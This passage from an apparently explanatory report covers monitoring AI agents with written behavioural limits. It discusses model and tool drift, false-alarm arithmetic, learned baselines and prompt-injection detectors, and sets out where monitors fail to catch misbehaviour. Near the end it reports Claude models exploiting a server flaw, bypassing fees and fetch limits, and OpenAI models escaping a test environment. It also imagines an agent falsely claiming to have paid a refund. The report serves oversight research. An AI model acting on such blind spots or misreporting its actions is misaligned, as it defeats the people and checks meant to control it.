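That is a fall of 0.02 percentage points. If every probability in the model is uncertain by 10% of its own value, the standard deviation of the success rate is about 0.12 percentage points. But the approximation becomes unreliable for large changes, such as the rise from 30% to 45%, which is a relative increase of 50%.

### When the model changes

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in three months. The later version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which was enough to break software that ran the answers directly.

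Newer models also change their working habits between versions. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared agents on the same 110 programming tasks, using the same general-purpose software around each model:

| Model | Average tool calls per task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 43.4 |
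| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 |

A deployer couldn't have predicted these figures by extending a trend. An alarm set at 40 calls for Opus 4.8 would have gone off on the average task with Opus 5. A limit suited to GPT-5.4 would be almost twice as loose as intended if applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. The two GPT-5.5 rows show that changing the effort setting can matter as much as changing the model.

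The software around the model affects which actions a rule covers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, Opus 4.7 made 92% of its edits with the built-in editing tool. It made only 37% of its edits that way in the general-purpose software, where it often used system commands instead. A rule that checked only the editing tool would therefore miss most edits after a move from Claude Code to the general-purpose software.

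Some of the differences between two versions will be due to chance. To measure how much, Badertdinov and Golubev divided repeated runs of the same agent into halves and compared the halves on six measures, such as the number of tool calls and the share spent exploring files. About 31% of these comparisons showed a difference on at least one measure, but fewer than 1% did on three or more. They then compared 60 pairs of different models with nearly equal success rates, and 97% of the pairs differed on three or more measures, which success rates alone would not have shown. A deployer could likewise compare repeated runs of the old version with each other before comparing the old version with the new one.

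Deployers who train their own models can also cause abrupt changes. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent that made several tool calls at once in 41% of its tool-using steps after one round of training and in 0.2% after the next.

A deployer may not know that a hosted model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services hourly for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, although the researchers had no independent record to confirm them. The method compares the probabilities a model assigns to its next word or part of a word, and costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices. It can detect a change, but it can't show whether the refund agent now makes worse decisions.

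Choosing a dated model version may not prevent an envelope from going out of date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that found a strong effect in May 2026. None of eight repetitions in June found the effect, though they used the same procedure and the same dated version of GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the difference to an unannounced update, but this is a single case and they had no confirmation from the provider.

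A count of software errors would probably not reveal such a change, since a bad refund can go through without any error message. The shop can instead save a set of requests and run them again at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes between versions t and t+1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to a person. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 saved requests get a different outcome, D is 5%. Suppose 30 of those changes correct old mistakes and 20 introduce new ones. The agent is then better on average but worse for 20 customers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this pattern in real model updates, and found no single signal, such as the model's confidence, that reliably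 predicted which cases would get worse, so somebody has to read the 50 cases. D also doesn't count changes within a type of outcome, such as refunding $60 instead of $45.

### When a tool changes under the same name

A tool's supplier can change what information the tool requires, what it does or what it can access. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a checker for such changes. Each tool has a versioned contract that specifies the tool's name, the permissions a caller needs, the valid inputs and the strongest effect the tool may have, such as reading, writing or destroying data.

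Each contract also contains a fingerprint of the approved technical description of the service behind the tool. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the contents of the description file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. When ToolContractGate starts, it recalculates each fingerprint and blocks calls under any contract whose stored fingerprint doesn't match.

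ToolContractGate applies ten checks to each call and recommends allowing it, allowing it with a warning, holding it for review or blocking it. If several checks fail, the most severe result applies. The shop's software has to carry out the recommendation. ToolContractGate also has a trial mode that reports violations without blocking calls.

Gupta tested the checker on 45 constructed cases. It detected all 35 unsafe ones, blocking 29, sending three for review and warning about three, and it allowed all ten safe ones. Checking only the input format detected eight of the unsafe cases. The average check took 0.18 milliseconds. The rules work on the cases written for them, but ten safe cases are too few to estimate how often the checker would block legitimate calls in a real shop.

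None of the 45 cases involved a changed file, so Gupta tested the fingerprints separately. The checker compares fingerprints only at startup, so it didn't detect a file edited while it was running until it was restarted. A shop that restarts its software once a month could go a month without noticing a change.

ToolContractGate can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if the tool's description stays the same. Suppose the payment company starts adding the original shipping cost to every refund. The agent requests a $60 refund, the contract and fingerprint match, and every check passes. The customer receives $67, but the agent's log shows $60. The shop would find the difference only by comparing the log with its bank records.

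Tools do change in this way. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 published tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their usual variation, although the recorded software versions stayed the same. Three were weather tools, whose responses changed with the weather. Three others changed after a reinstallation, probably because it brought in a different version of a supporting library. The seventh recommended documentation, and its answers gradually drifted from the originals. None of the changes appeared malicious.

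ProbeID records a trusted tool's answers to a set of test requests, then repeats some or all of them later and compares the answers. In one experiment, the researchers replaced tools with altered copies. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The agent's task success rate was 100% either way, so it would not have revealed the problem. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behavior. A full check can take 512 calls per tool, and the calls must be harmless. The shop could test order lookups this way, but testing refunds would require a test version of the payment system.

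An agent may also work differently for a short time after its surroundings change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) found that agents averaged 10.7 rounds of tool use per task before a change, 12.7 on the first affected task and 11.2 by the fourth. A monthly average could hide this rise. One of the models shown, GPT-5.4, had no similar rise, so steady tool use doesn't prove that the surroundings stayed the same.

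A change in permissions can leave even less evidence. If an administrator gives the lookup tool access to customers' payment details, the agent's calls look the same as before, and only the results contain more data. To catch the change, the shop would have to compare the tool's actual access with the envelope.

### When the deployer changes its own rules

If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days but doesn't update the checker, the checker will block valid refunds for items returned in the second month. These false alarms are easy to recognize, because they share a cause and customers will complain. If the shop shortens the period to 14 days instead, the old checker will allow refunds up to 16 days late, and customers are unlikely to complain about those.

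Updating the agent's instructions does not ensure that the agent follows the new ones. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared coding agents with old and new versions of written instructions. With the new version, four agents took the newly required action 23 percentage points more often on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 62% to about 81%, so it still omitted the action in roughly a fifth of cases. The shop therefore needs to update the checker as well as the instructions, preferably at the same time, and record both versions with every action. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether a late refund broke the rule that applied that day.

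Instructions sometimes change without proper approval. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), X's chatbot Grok ran on altered instructions three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or bad updates. A fingerprint of the approved instructions, stored where the people who edit them can't change it, would reveal such a change.

### Expiry dates and changes agreed in advance

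An envelope can include an expiry date. In the Agent Reliability Profile, Hsu and colleagues combine a period of validity with a list of changes that end it early. Both of their example Profiles last one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first.

The changes that would ordinarily void a Profile include:

- use in a new domain
- a more consequential class of action
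- the removal of a critical control
- new access
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behavior

Other changes require only partial retesting, and some don't affect the claim. The draft doesn't specify exactly which changes need a full evaluation. The shop would need to repeat the whole trial if it switched to a new model version, but only the refund cases if it extended its return period. Changing the phone number at the bottom of its emails would require no testing.

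The list works only for changes that the deployer knows about. The expiry date limits how long a change can go unnoticed, but only if the shop repeats its tests instead of signing the same document again.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for some changes in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a program that reads medical scans so that it works with another brand of scanner.

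The Profile mainly identifies changes that end an approval, while the FDA's plan identifies changes that an existing approval covers. The shop could use both. In December, it could agree to expect 45% of requests to be for refunds from December 26 to January 31, and to set the alarm at 300 an hour for that period. The old figures would return automatically on February 1, so nobody would have to remember to lower the alarm. The shop could also agree to let a new model version go live if, on the 1,000 saved requests, it makes no unauthorized payments and no more errors than the old version.

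The comparison is imperfect because the FDA is independent of the manufacturer, whereas the shop would approve its own plan. A device maker also usually decides when to release a new version, but the shop may be using a hosted model that its developer can change without notice, and the shop can't approve a change under its plan if it doesn't know about it.

### Whether the envelope should follow the agent

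A fixed envelope becomes less accurate over time, and one that automatically follows the agent's recorded behavior can come to accept misbehavior. Suppose the average refund is $50 at launch and rises by 5% a month as the agent becomes more generous. If the alarm compares each month with the previous one and allows a 10% increase, it will never go off. After a year the average refund will be about $90, and at 48,000 refunds a month, the shop will be paying $1.9 million a month more than at launch. An alarm that compared each month with the original $50 would go off in the second month.

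But suppose the shop had raised its prices by 15%. The average refund would rise to $57.50 for a good reason, and the fixed alarm would go off every month until somebody corrected it. A person can't tell from the refund amounts alone whether prices rose or the agent became more generous, but can check the price list.

Some proposals rebuild the learned baseline after a known change instead of adjusting it continuously. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent whenever its model's provider releases a new version, discard the old baseline and make the agent pass a new validation before returning to work. *Recursive Governance* warns that keeping the old baseline could cause false alarms or a false sense of coverage. The new baseline will still include any bad behavior that the validation doesn't catch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ProbeID, which will accept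 wrong answers if its reference answers came from a compromised tool.

These are arguments from how the methods work. How often learned baselines absorb gradual misbehavior by deployed agents appears to be unmeasured.

Progent applies stricter permissions automatically and requires approval for looser ones, which is a reasonable way to reduce the number of reviews. This rule doesn't work for expected frequencies, because a lower number is not always safer. If the agent starts refusing valid claims, it will pay fewer refunds, and automatically lowering the forecast would hide the problem.

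The shop could let software propose new figures but require a person to approve them. The reviewer should look for a reason outside the agent's logs, such as a new price list. They should also compare the proposal with both the launch version and the latest one. Otherwise, twelve small changes could each seem reasonable even if nobody would have approved their combined effect.

Review time depends on how many cases the reviewer reads. Suppose a new model version changes the outcome of 50 of 1,000 saved requests, and the reviewer also reads 100 of the other 950 to look for wrong amounts or bad advice. At three minutes each, the 150 cases take seven and a half hours. The shop can probably spare a day's work each month for an agent that pays out $2.4 million. A bank with 20,000 agents would need 150,000 hours a month, or more than 900 full-time reviewers. It would have to share tests between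 agents, fully review only the riskiest ones, or record which components each agent depends on and retest only the agents affected by a change.

The reviews are also only worth doing if they are careful. Participants in Yan's experiment often approved actions that went beyond what they had requested, and a manager who receives a proposed update every week may become just as lenient. The envelope would then follow the agent's behavior almost as closely as if software updated it automatically.

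## How many false alarms an envelope produces

A manager who approves updates carelessly may treat alarms the same way, especially if almost all of them are false. Almost all are likely to be false when misaligned behavior is rare. Suppose 10 of the refund agent's one million tool calls in a month are misaligned, and the checker catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable calls. The shop gets 8 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

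### The base-rate calculation

The base rate, b, is the share of all actions that are in fact unacceptable. Let d be the share of unacceptable actions that the checker flags, and f the share of acceptable actions that it flags by mistake. Out of N actions, the checker raises bdN true alarms and (1 − b)fN false ones. Dividing the true alarms by the total removes N:

share of alarms that are true = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

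For the shop, b is 0.00001, d is 0.8 and f is 0.001, so the share is 0.8%, or one alarm in 126.

Catching all ten misaligned calls would hardly help, since only 1% of the checker's alarms would then be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth instead would raise that share to 7%. For half the alarms to be true, the checker could wrongly flag only as many acceptable calls as the 8 misaligned ones it catches. That is about 8 in a million, 125 times fewer than in the example.

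The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate, which the shop can only guess before launch. If 1,000 of the million calls were misaligned, the same checker would raise 800 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so 44% of its alarms would be true. A trial with a lot of planted misbehavior can therefore make a checker's alarms look more reliable than they will be for an agent that rarely misbehaves.

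In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that looks for intruders in computer logs. He imagined an office with a few dozen users, a million log records a day, and two attempted intrusions a day that each affect ten records, which makes the base rate 20 in a million. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are true if the software detects every intrusion, and 58% if it detects 70% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are true even with perfect detection.

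Axelsson concluded that intrusion-detection software is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. He compared his requirement with the few published tests he could find. All the systems that looked for unusual behavior had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some systems that looked for known attacks came close to the requirement, though he doubted that results from simulated traffic would hold elsewhere.

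He found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. By that standard, 8 false alarms in a million calls is a lenient target for the shop.

A low share of true alarms can still be acceptable if each alarm is quick to check. At three minutes each, the shop's 1,008 alarms take about 50 hours a month to check, or just over six hours for each misaligned call found. That may be worth the time to stop large fraudulent refunds, but not to find curt emails. False alarms do more harm if the checker blocks calls instead of reporting them, because customers then wait until someone reviews the block.

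The number of false alarms also depends on what the checker counts as one case. The envelope's alarm for more than 200 refunds in an hour runs one check per hour, or about 720 a month. If 1% of those checks raised a false alarm, the shop would get about seven a month, compared with 10,000 at the same rate on individual calls.

### The arithmetic of omissions

An incomplete list of permitted actions can produce far more false alarms than this. If 2% of legitimate calls fall outside the refund agent's list, the shop gets 20,000 false alarms a month, 2,500 times as many as the half-true target allows.

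The effect on a task depends on its length. If omissions strike calls independently, the chance that a task with n calls raises at least one alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

This gives about 10% for a task with five calls and 64% for one with fifty. At the shop, about 19,000 of the 200,000 monthly requests would raise an alarm. The coding agents that Badertdinov and Golubev compared averaged 13 to 48 calls per task, so roughly 23% to 62% of their tasks would raise one. To keep alarms below 5% of fifty-call tasks, the list would have to cover 99.9% of legitimate calls. A list that works well for a refund agent may therefore be unusable for an agent that runs for an hour at a time.

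Omissions are rarely independent. A forgotten operation, such as a gift return, can raise several alarms in one task and none in the others. If all five calls in each affected task fell outside the list, the same 20,000 alarms would come from only 4,000 requests. Fewer customers would notice, and the shop could remove all the alarms with one new rule.

### Learning normal behavior from records

A deployer can have software derive the list from recorded runs instead of writing it by hand. Security researchers developed both approaches in the 1990s for Unix, an operating system in which some programs run with more access than the people who start them. An attacker who takes over such a program gets its access.

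Ko's group took the written approach in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995). They wrote a specification of what each program should do, based on its function and the site's security policy, and a monitor reported any departure. They did not need to know a program's weaknesses in advance. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt later added a formal framework for the specifications and built a real-time detector on it in *Execution monitoring of security-critical programs in distributed systems* (1997).

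In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues logged programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. They recorded only the order of the calls, ignoring details such as the file's name. They found that short stretches of calls are very consistent, even though a long run almost never repeats exactly.

The same idea works for tool calls. Suppose the shop records a normal conversation in which the agent makes these calls: lookup, lookup, refund, email. Software slides a window three calls wide along the record and stores each sequence it finds:

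- lookup, lookup, refund
- lookup, refund, email

A new conversation consists of the actions "lookup, refund, refund, email". Its two windows are "lookup, refund, refund" and "refund, refund, email", and neither is in the database, so both are mismatches. The software can also score how unusual each window is by counting the positions in which it differs from the closest stored sequence. Here each window differs in one of its three positions. A deployer sets a threshold for this score, and a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

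Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji used this scoring method with windows of ten calls in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998). Their database for sendmail, a complicated email program, needed only 1,318 sequences.

They distinguished normal behavior from legal behavior. When a program runs out of disk space and handles the error as instructed, its behavior is legal but not normal, and its owner would want to know. They argued that a written specification tends to allow such behavior because its author cannot easily tell in advance what will be normal. A learned baseline has the opposite weakness, since it flags acceptable behavior that didn't occur while the software was recording.

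Hofmeyr and colleagues measured how often false alarms occurred during ordinary work. They recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over two weeks, built a database from 700 jobs chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. With the threshold just low enough to detect the one attack they had, the software raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Building the database from 1,400 jobs instead halved the rate.

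Some of the false alarms were useful because they revealed a fault that needed fixing, even though there had been no attack. A database built from the first 700 jobs in order produced only six false alarms, and three of those came from attempts to print on a machine that had lost its connection to the printing service.

A baseline may also not transfer between organizations. The researchers recorded the same print program at MIT and the University of New Mexico, and only 141 sequences appeared in both databases, making up 40% of New Mexico's and 29% of MIT's. A baseline that a vendor trains on one shop's refund agent could therefore cause many false alarms at another shop, even if the agent is identical.

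### How TraceAegis models an agent

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language-model agents. The system records each tool call's input, output and place in the sequence. It collects these from the gateway between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It receives symptom keywords, uses a tool to find suitable departments, and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch the checklists in either order. If a baseline stored whole sequences and contained only one order, it would flag the other.

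TraceAegis avoids this by sorting tools into levels according to where they appear in the recorded runs. Tools on the same level can come in any order. TraceAegis then splits each run into units that pass through the levels one at a time, so the patient's run becomes one unit ending in orthopedics and another ending in psychiatry. A new run that visits psychiatry before orthopedics produces the same two units.

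A language model then writes the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. If one recorded patient with knee pain and another with arm pain went to orthopedics, the condition for orthopedics becomes knee or arm pain. TraceAegis first checks a new run for units that never appeared in the records, such as fetching a department's checklist before asking about symptoms. If the order is familiar, a language model compares the run's details with these conditions. A run in which the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the first check and fail the second.

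Liu and colleagues report precision and recall, from which false-alarm rates can be calculated. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of abnormal runs in the hospital test and wrongly flagged about 3% of acceptable ones, or 10 out of 300. Without the division into levels, it wrongly flagged about 49%. With Gemma-3-27B, the complete system wrongly flagged 36%.

A much smaller share of alarms would be true at a realistic base rate. Half the runs in the hospital test were abnormal, and 97% of the alarms TraceAegis raised with DeepSeek-V3 were true. Suppose instead that the shop's ten misaligned calls fall in ten different requests out of 200,000. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, TraceAegis would raise about 10 true alarms and 6,700 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 700 would be true.

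### Measured false-alarm rates

Two other results need careful reading because the detectors don't compare an agent with a statement of its expected behavior. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) describes a language model trained to recognize attacks in records of agents' actions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests fifteen prompt injection detectors, which look for hidden instructions in the text that tools return.

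| Source | What it tests | Acceptable cases | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Written rules for agents (ContrAgent) | Safe runs from 23 models | Under 1% for 19 models, 4.5% for the worst |
| Liu and colleagues | Learned baseline for agents | About 300 runs in each of two settings | 1% to 36% of runs |
| Hofmeyr and colleagues | Learned baseline for a print program | 2,066 print jobs | About 1 alarm per 100 jobs |
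| Del Rosario | Attack classifier for agents | 15 runs | 67% of runs |
| Liu | Prompt-injection detectors for agents | 339 and 1,533 tool outputs | 0% to 93% of outputs |

Even if only 1% of runs raised a false alarm, the shop would get 2,000 false alarms a month. Only ContrAgent tests part of a written envelope, and it tests the rules but not the expected frequencies. Only the print study measured false alarms in everyday use. Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where it found 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the order of calls. They don't report how often it flagged the company's ordinary runs.

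The 67% false-alarm rate has circulated without its context. For example, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) cites it without the sample size. Del Rosario's model labeled 10 of 15 benign runs malicious and the other five suspicious. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The model labeled only 9 of 15 malicious runs malicious, so a benign run was slightly more likely than an attack to get that label.

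Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. The model had apparently learned to treat any sequence of several steps as suspicious. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model classified it as data theft. Del Rosario then gave the model instructions saying that most business workflows are benign, listed the signs of benign and malicious workflows, and added two worked examples, including the same reporting workflow. The results did not change. He recommends using the model only to alert a person, never to block actions. The experiment shows how badly a detector can perform without enough examples of ordinary work, but it doesn't measure the effect of a deployer writing down what ordinary work is.

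Liu's October test used far more cases. He ran the correct tool calls supplied with each task in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any language model or attack, so every tool output was harmless. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 30% of the outputs on AgentDojo and 67% on τ-bench. Another detector, PIGuard, classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged nothing on either benchmark.

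Tests on ordinary text did not predict these differences. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Results on one agent benchmark predicted results on the other fairly well, so a deployer can learn something about false alarms from another agent's tool outputs, but little from ordinary text. Liu recommends testing on tool outputs from the agent being deployed.

We can use the same data to roughly check the independence assumption. The AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each. If ProtectAI v2's false alarms were independent across outputs, about 71% of tasks would have had at least one, and the actual figure was 69%. On τ-bench, with 2.3 outputs per task, we would expect about 92% under independence, but the actual figure was 80%, so the alarms were clustered in fewer tasks. The simple formula can be nearly right or noticeably too high, depending on the agent.

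Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more attacks. On a mixed set of harmless and attacked AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard caught about 74% of the attacks at its normal setting while flagging 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2% of the attacks. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text resembling tool outputs, caught 82% at the same 1% false alarm rate.

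None of these tests is large enough to show that a detector meets the shop's target. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,533 τ-bench outputs, but this result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2,000 in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 8 in a million, the shop would need about 375,000 acceptable calls without a false alarm. Its agent makes that many calls in 11 days, but somebody would have to check whether any flagged calls were acceptable.

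Test results can also be too favorable if the detector was trained on the same tasks. Zavrak trained attack detectors on records of tool calls and scored them by how often they rated an attacked session as more suspicious than a normal one, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors given only tool names, response lengths and similar data scored 90% on the tasks they were trained on, but 64% on new tasks. Scores for detectors given the contents of the calls fell less, from 99% to 89%. A shop whose customers start making a new kind of request should therefore expect more errors than a vendor's test suggests.

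### Google's two-stage detector

In September, Google began a private preview of Agent Anomaly Detection, a service that reviews the records of agents running on its business platform. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a fast statistical check scans all traffic for unusual sessions, and a language model then examines only those. Each finding comes with a severity level, an explanation and a recommended action.

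Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that lists a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the listing tool over and over until it has retrieved the entire catalog. Nothing fails and no explicit rule forbids it, but the pattern is unusual. The user might be someone copying the catalog or an employee doing a stock count, and the statistics alone aren't enough to tell which. A deployer who had written down that stock counts happen on the last day of each month could settle many such cases.

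Google is working on letting customers define anomalies for their own business, using both plain-language descriptions and fixed rules. The service would then combine a learned baseline with something close to a written envelope. Before relying on their definitions, customers could test them on past traffic to measure the false-alarm rate for their own agents.

### Finding false alarms before blocking anything

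A one-month trial in which the checker only reports violations would reveal almost every common omission. If staff forgot an operation that occurs in one of every 10,000 requests, it would turn up about 20 times in a month, whereas a test of 1,000 requests would have less than a 10% chance of including it. The trial would still miss seasonal operations that fall outside that month, such as January's gift returns if it ran in October.

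The risk is that real misbehavior also goes through. The shop could enforce its most important limits, such as the $200 cap, from the first day and only report breaches of the others. Staff shouldn't add every flagged action to the permitted list just to stop the alarms, since some of those actions may be real misbehavior.

Changing the format of a detector's input can sometimes reduce false alarms easily. When Liu removed field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20% to 7%, with about the same detection rate. Another detector, Sheltron, lets the deployer label where a text came from. Labeling tool results as tool results instead of "other" cut its false alarms on τ-bench from 86% to 4%. These changes helped much less once Liu required a false-alarm rate of 1%, so they mainly correct careless configuration.

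### Sorting and combining alarms

A shop can also group alarms by task, so a reviewer reads the conversation only once if a gift return triggers three alarms. Grouping by cause helps even more, because 2,000 alarms from one missing rule need only one decision. Grouping doesn't help the customers, though, because a single block can prevent the agent from finishing. Liu therefore counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs.

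The shop could also wait for a second alarm from the same task before interrupting anyone. If each call independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, only about two of the shop's 200,000 requests would have two or more in a month. The real number would be higher, because one omission often affects several calls in a task. But the shop would miss any task with only one misaligned call, such as a single wrongful refund.

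*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a related proposal for computer security, using "waiting-time policies" to decide when to respond to a detector's signals. It argues that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Waiting suits some actions better than others. The shop can't recall a sent email, but it can hold a refund for an hour with little harm.

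Grading alarms by severity lets reviewers focus on the calls that could do the most damage. Only 48,000 of the agent's million calls are refunds. If half of the ten misaligned calls are refunds, and the checker's error rates stay the same, refunds produce 4 true alarms and 48 false ones. The share of true alarms rises from 0.8% to 8% because misaligned calls are more common among refunds than among lookups. Someone can read a sample of the remaining alarms each week.

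A second review removes false alarms after the first check. Suppose a language model or a person confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. The shop could apply this to all alarms or only to those about refunds:

| Alarms that reach the manager | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Refunds only | 4 | 48 | 8% |
| All, after a second review | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |
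| Refunds only, after a second review | 3.6 | 2.4 | 60% |

The last row meets the target that half the alarms be true, but the manager hears about fewer than four of the ten misaligned calls. These figures are invented and based on the assumption that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's. A second language model that reads the same record may misjudge the same cases. It will do better if it has information the first check lacked, such as the customer's order history or the written envelope.

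Adding another detector that can raise alarms on its own increases false alarms, as Hofmeyr and colleagues pointed out. If three independent detectors each miss 20% of misaligned calls, together they miss 0.8%, but their false alarms add up to about 3,000 a month. To reduce false alarms, the shop has to require detectors to agree before raising an alarm, which increases misses.

A human reviewer may also stop reading the alarms. If only one alarm in 126 is true, a reviewer who dismisses them all will be right more than 99% of the time. The shop could check for this with planted cases, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for approvals.

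## Which misaligned behavior an envelope catches

An alarm that everyone ignores stops nothing. An envelope catches a misaligned act only if three conditions hold:

1. The act leaves a trace that the checker can see.
2. The trace falls outside the stated bounds.
3. A person or a program acts on the alarm in time to prevent or limit the harm.

The chance of a catch is the product of three shares:

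P(catch) = t × o × a

Here t is the share of misaligned acts that leave a visible trace, o is the share of those traces that fall outside the bounds, and a is the share of the resulting alarms that lead to action in time. The 80% detection rate in the shop's base-rate example is t × o and doesn't include a. In Yan's experiment, people who approved or denied every action stopped 60% of overreach. If the shop's reviewers did equally well, a would be 0.6, and the shop would stop 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of misaligned calls.

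### Four cases at the shop

| What the refund agent does | Visible trace? | Outside the bounds? | Action in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to change a customer's address, which the envelope forbids | Yes, if it makes a tool call | Yes | Yes, the checker blocks the call |
| Proposes a $450 refund | Yes | Yes | The checker holds the payment, and the rest depends on the manager |
| Pays too many small refunds | Yes | Not individually, but perhaps in total | Depends on how often someone compares the totals |
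| Tells a customer that it paid a refund when it didn't | Partly | Not under the shop's current envelope | Only with a new check before the email goes out |

The address change is the easiest case, especially if the shop also removes write access to customer records from the agent's credential, which makes the change impossible as well as forbidden. With the $450 refund, the first two conditions hold, but the third fails if a manager approves the refund without looking at it.

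Suppose the agent becomes too generous with small refunds and pays 90% of requests instead of the expected 80%. At an average of $50, the 6,000 extra refunds cost $300,000 a month. Each refund is under the limit, and the average number per hour rises only from 67 to 75, far below the 200 that triggers the alarm.

The share of requests paid is a better signal. On a typical day with 2,000 refund requests, the shop expects to pay about 1,600, and chance would move that figure by more than 36 on only about one day in 20. A day with 1,800 refunds would stand out that same day, after a loss of about $10,000.

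A smaller shift is harder to interpret. If the agent pays 81% of requests, the 20 extra refunds a day are within ordinary variation. Over a month, the 600 extra refunds would be too many to be due to chance, but a batch of faulty products could explain them as easily as a change in the agent.

A sudden burst of refunds leaves less time to react. If the agent issued 400 refunds an hour at $199 each, the alarm at $15,000 would go off after about 11 minutes. If the alarm only sent a message and nobody read it for an hour, the shop would lose another $79,600. An alarm that also paused refunds would hold the loss to about $15,000.

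In the last case, the agent emails a customer that it has refunded $60 but never calls the payment tool. The shop's envelope permits the email and has no rule connecting what the agent writes to what it does. The shop could add a rule that the agent may confirm a refund only after the payment tool has returned a confirmation number for that order. Software could enforce this rule if all confirmations used a fixed template. If the agent writes its own emails, a person or a language model has to decide which ones count as confirmations.

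Some false statements have no log entry to contradict them. If the agent writes that it considered a complaint carefully, no tool call shows whether it did. A checker may also be unable to constrain the agent's final message. Tiffany and colleagues point out that Sapien can't, because sending that message involves no tool call.

### What Claude models did on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action by its Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers these actions much less severe than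 earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

The table below includes both groups, along with an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment. The verdicts are the author's analysis, not findings by Anthropic or OpenAI. Anyone can write a rule that fits an incident after reading about it, so the table's rules come only from the developer's own written limits or ordinary security advice, such as restricting an agent's credentials and connections.

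| Incident | Rule written beforehand | Would the rule have flagged it? (author's analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server | Connect only to the sites the task needs | Probably not |
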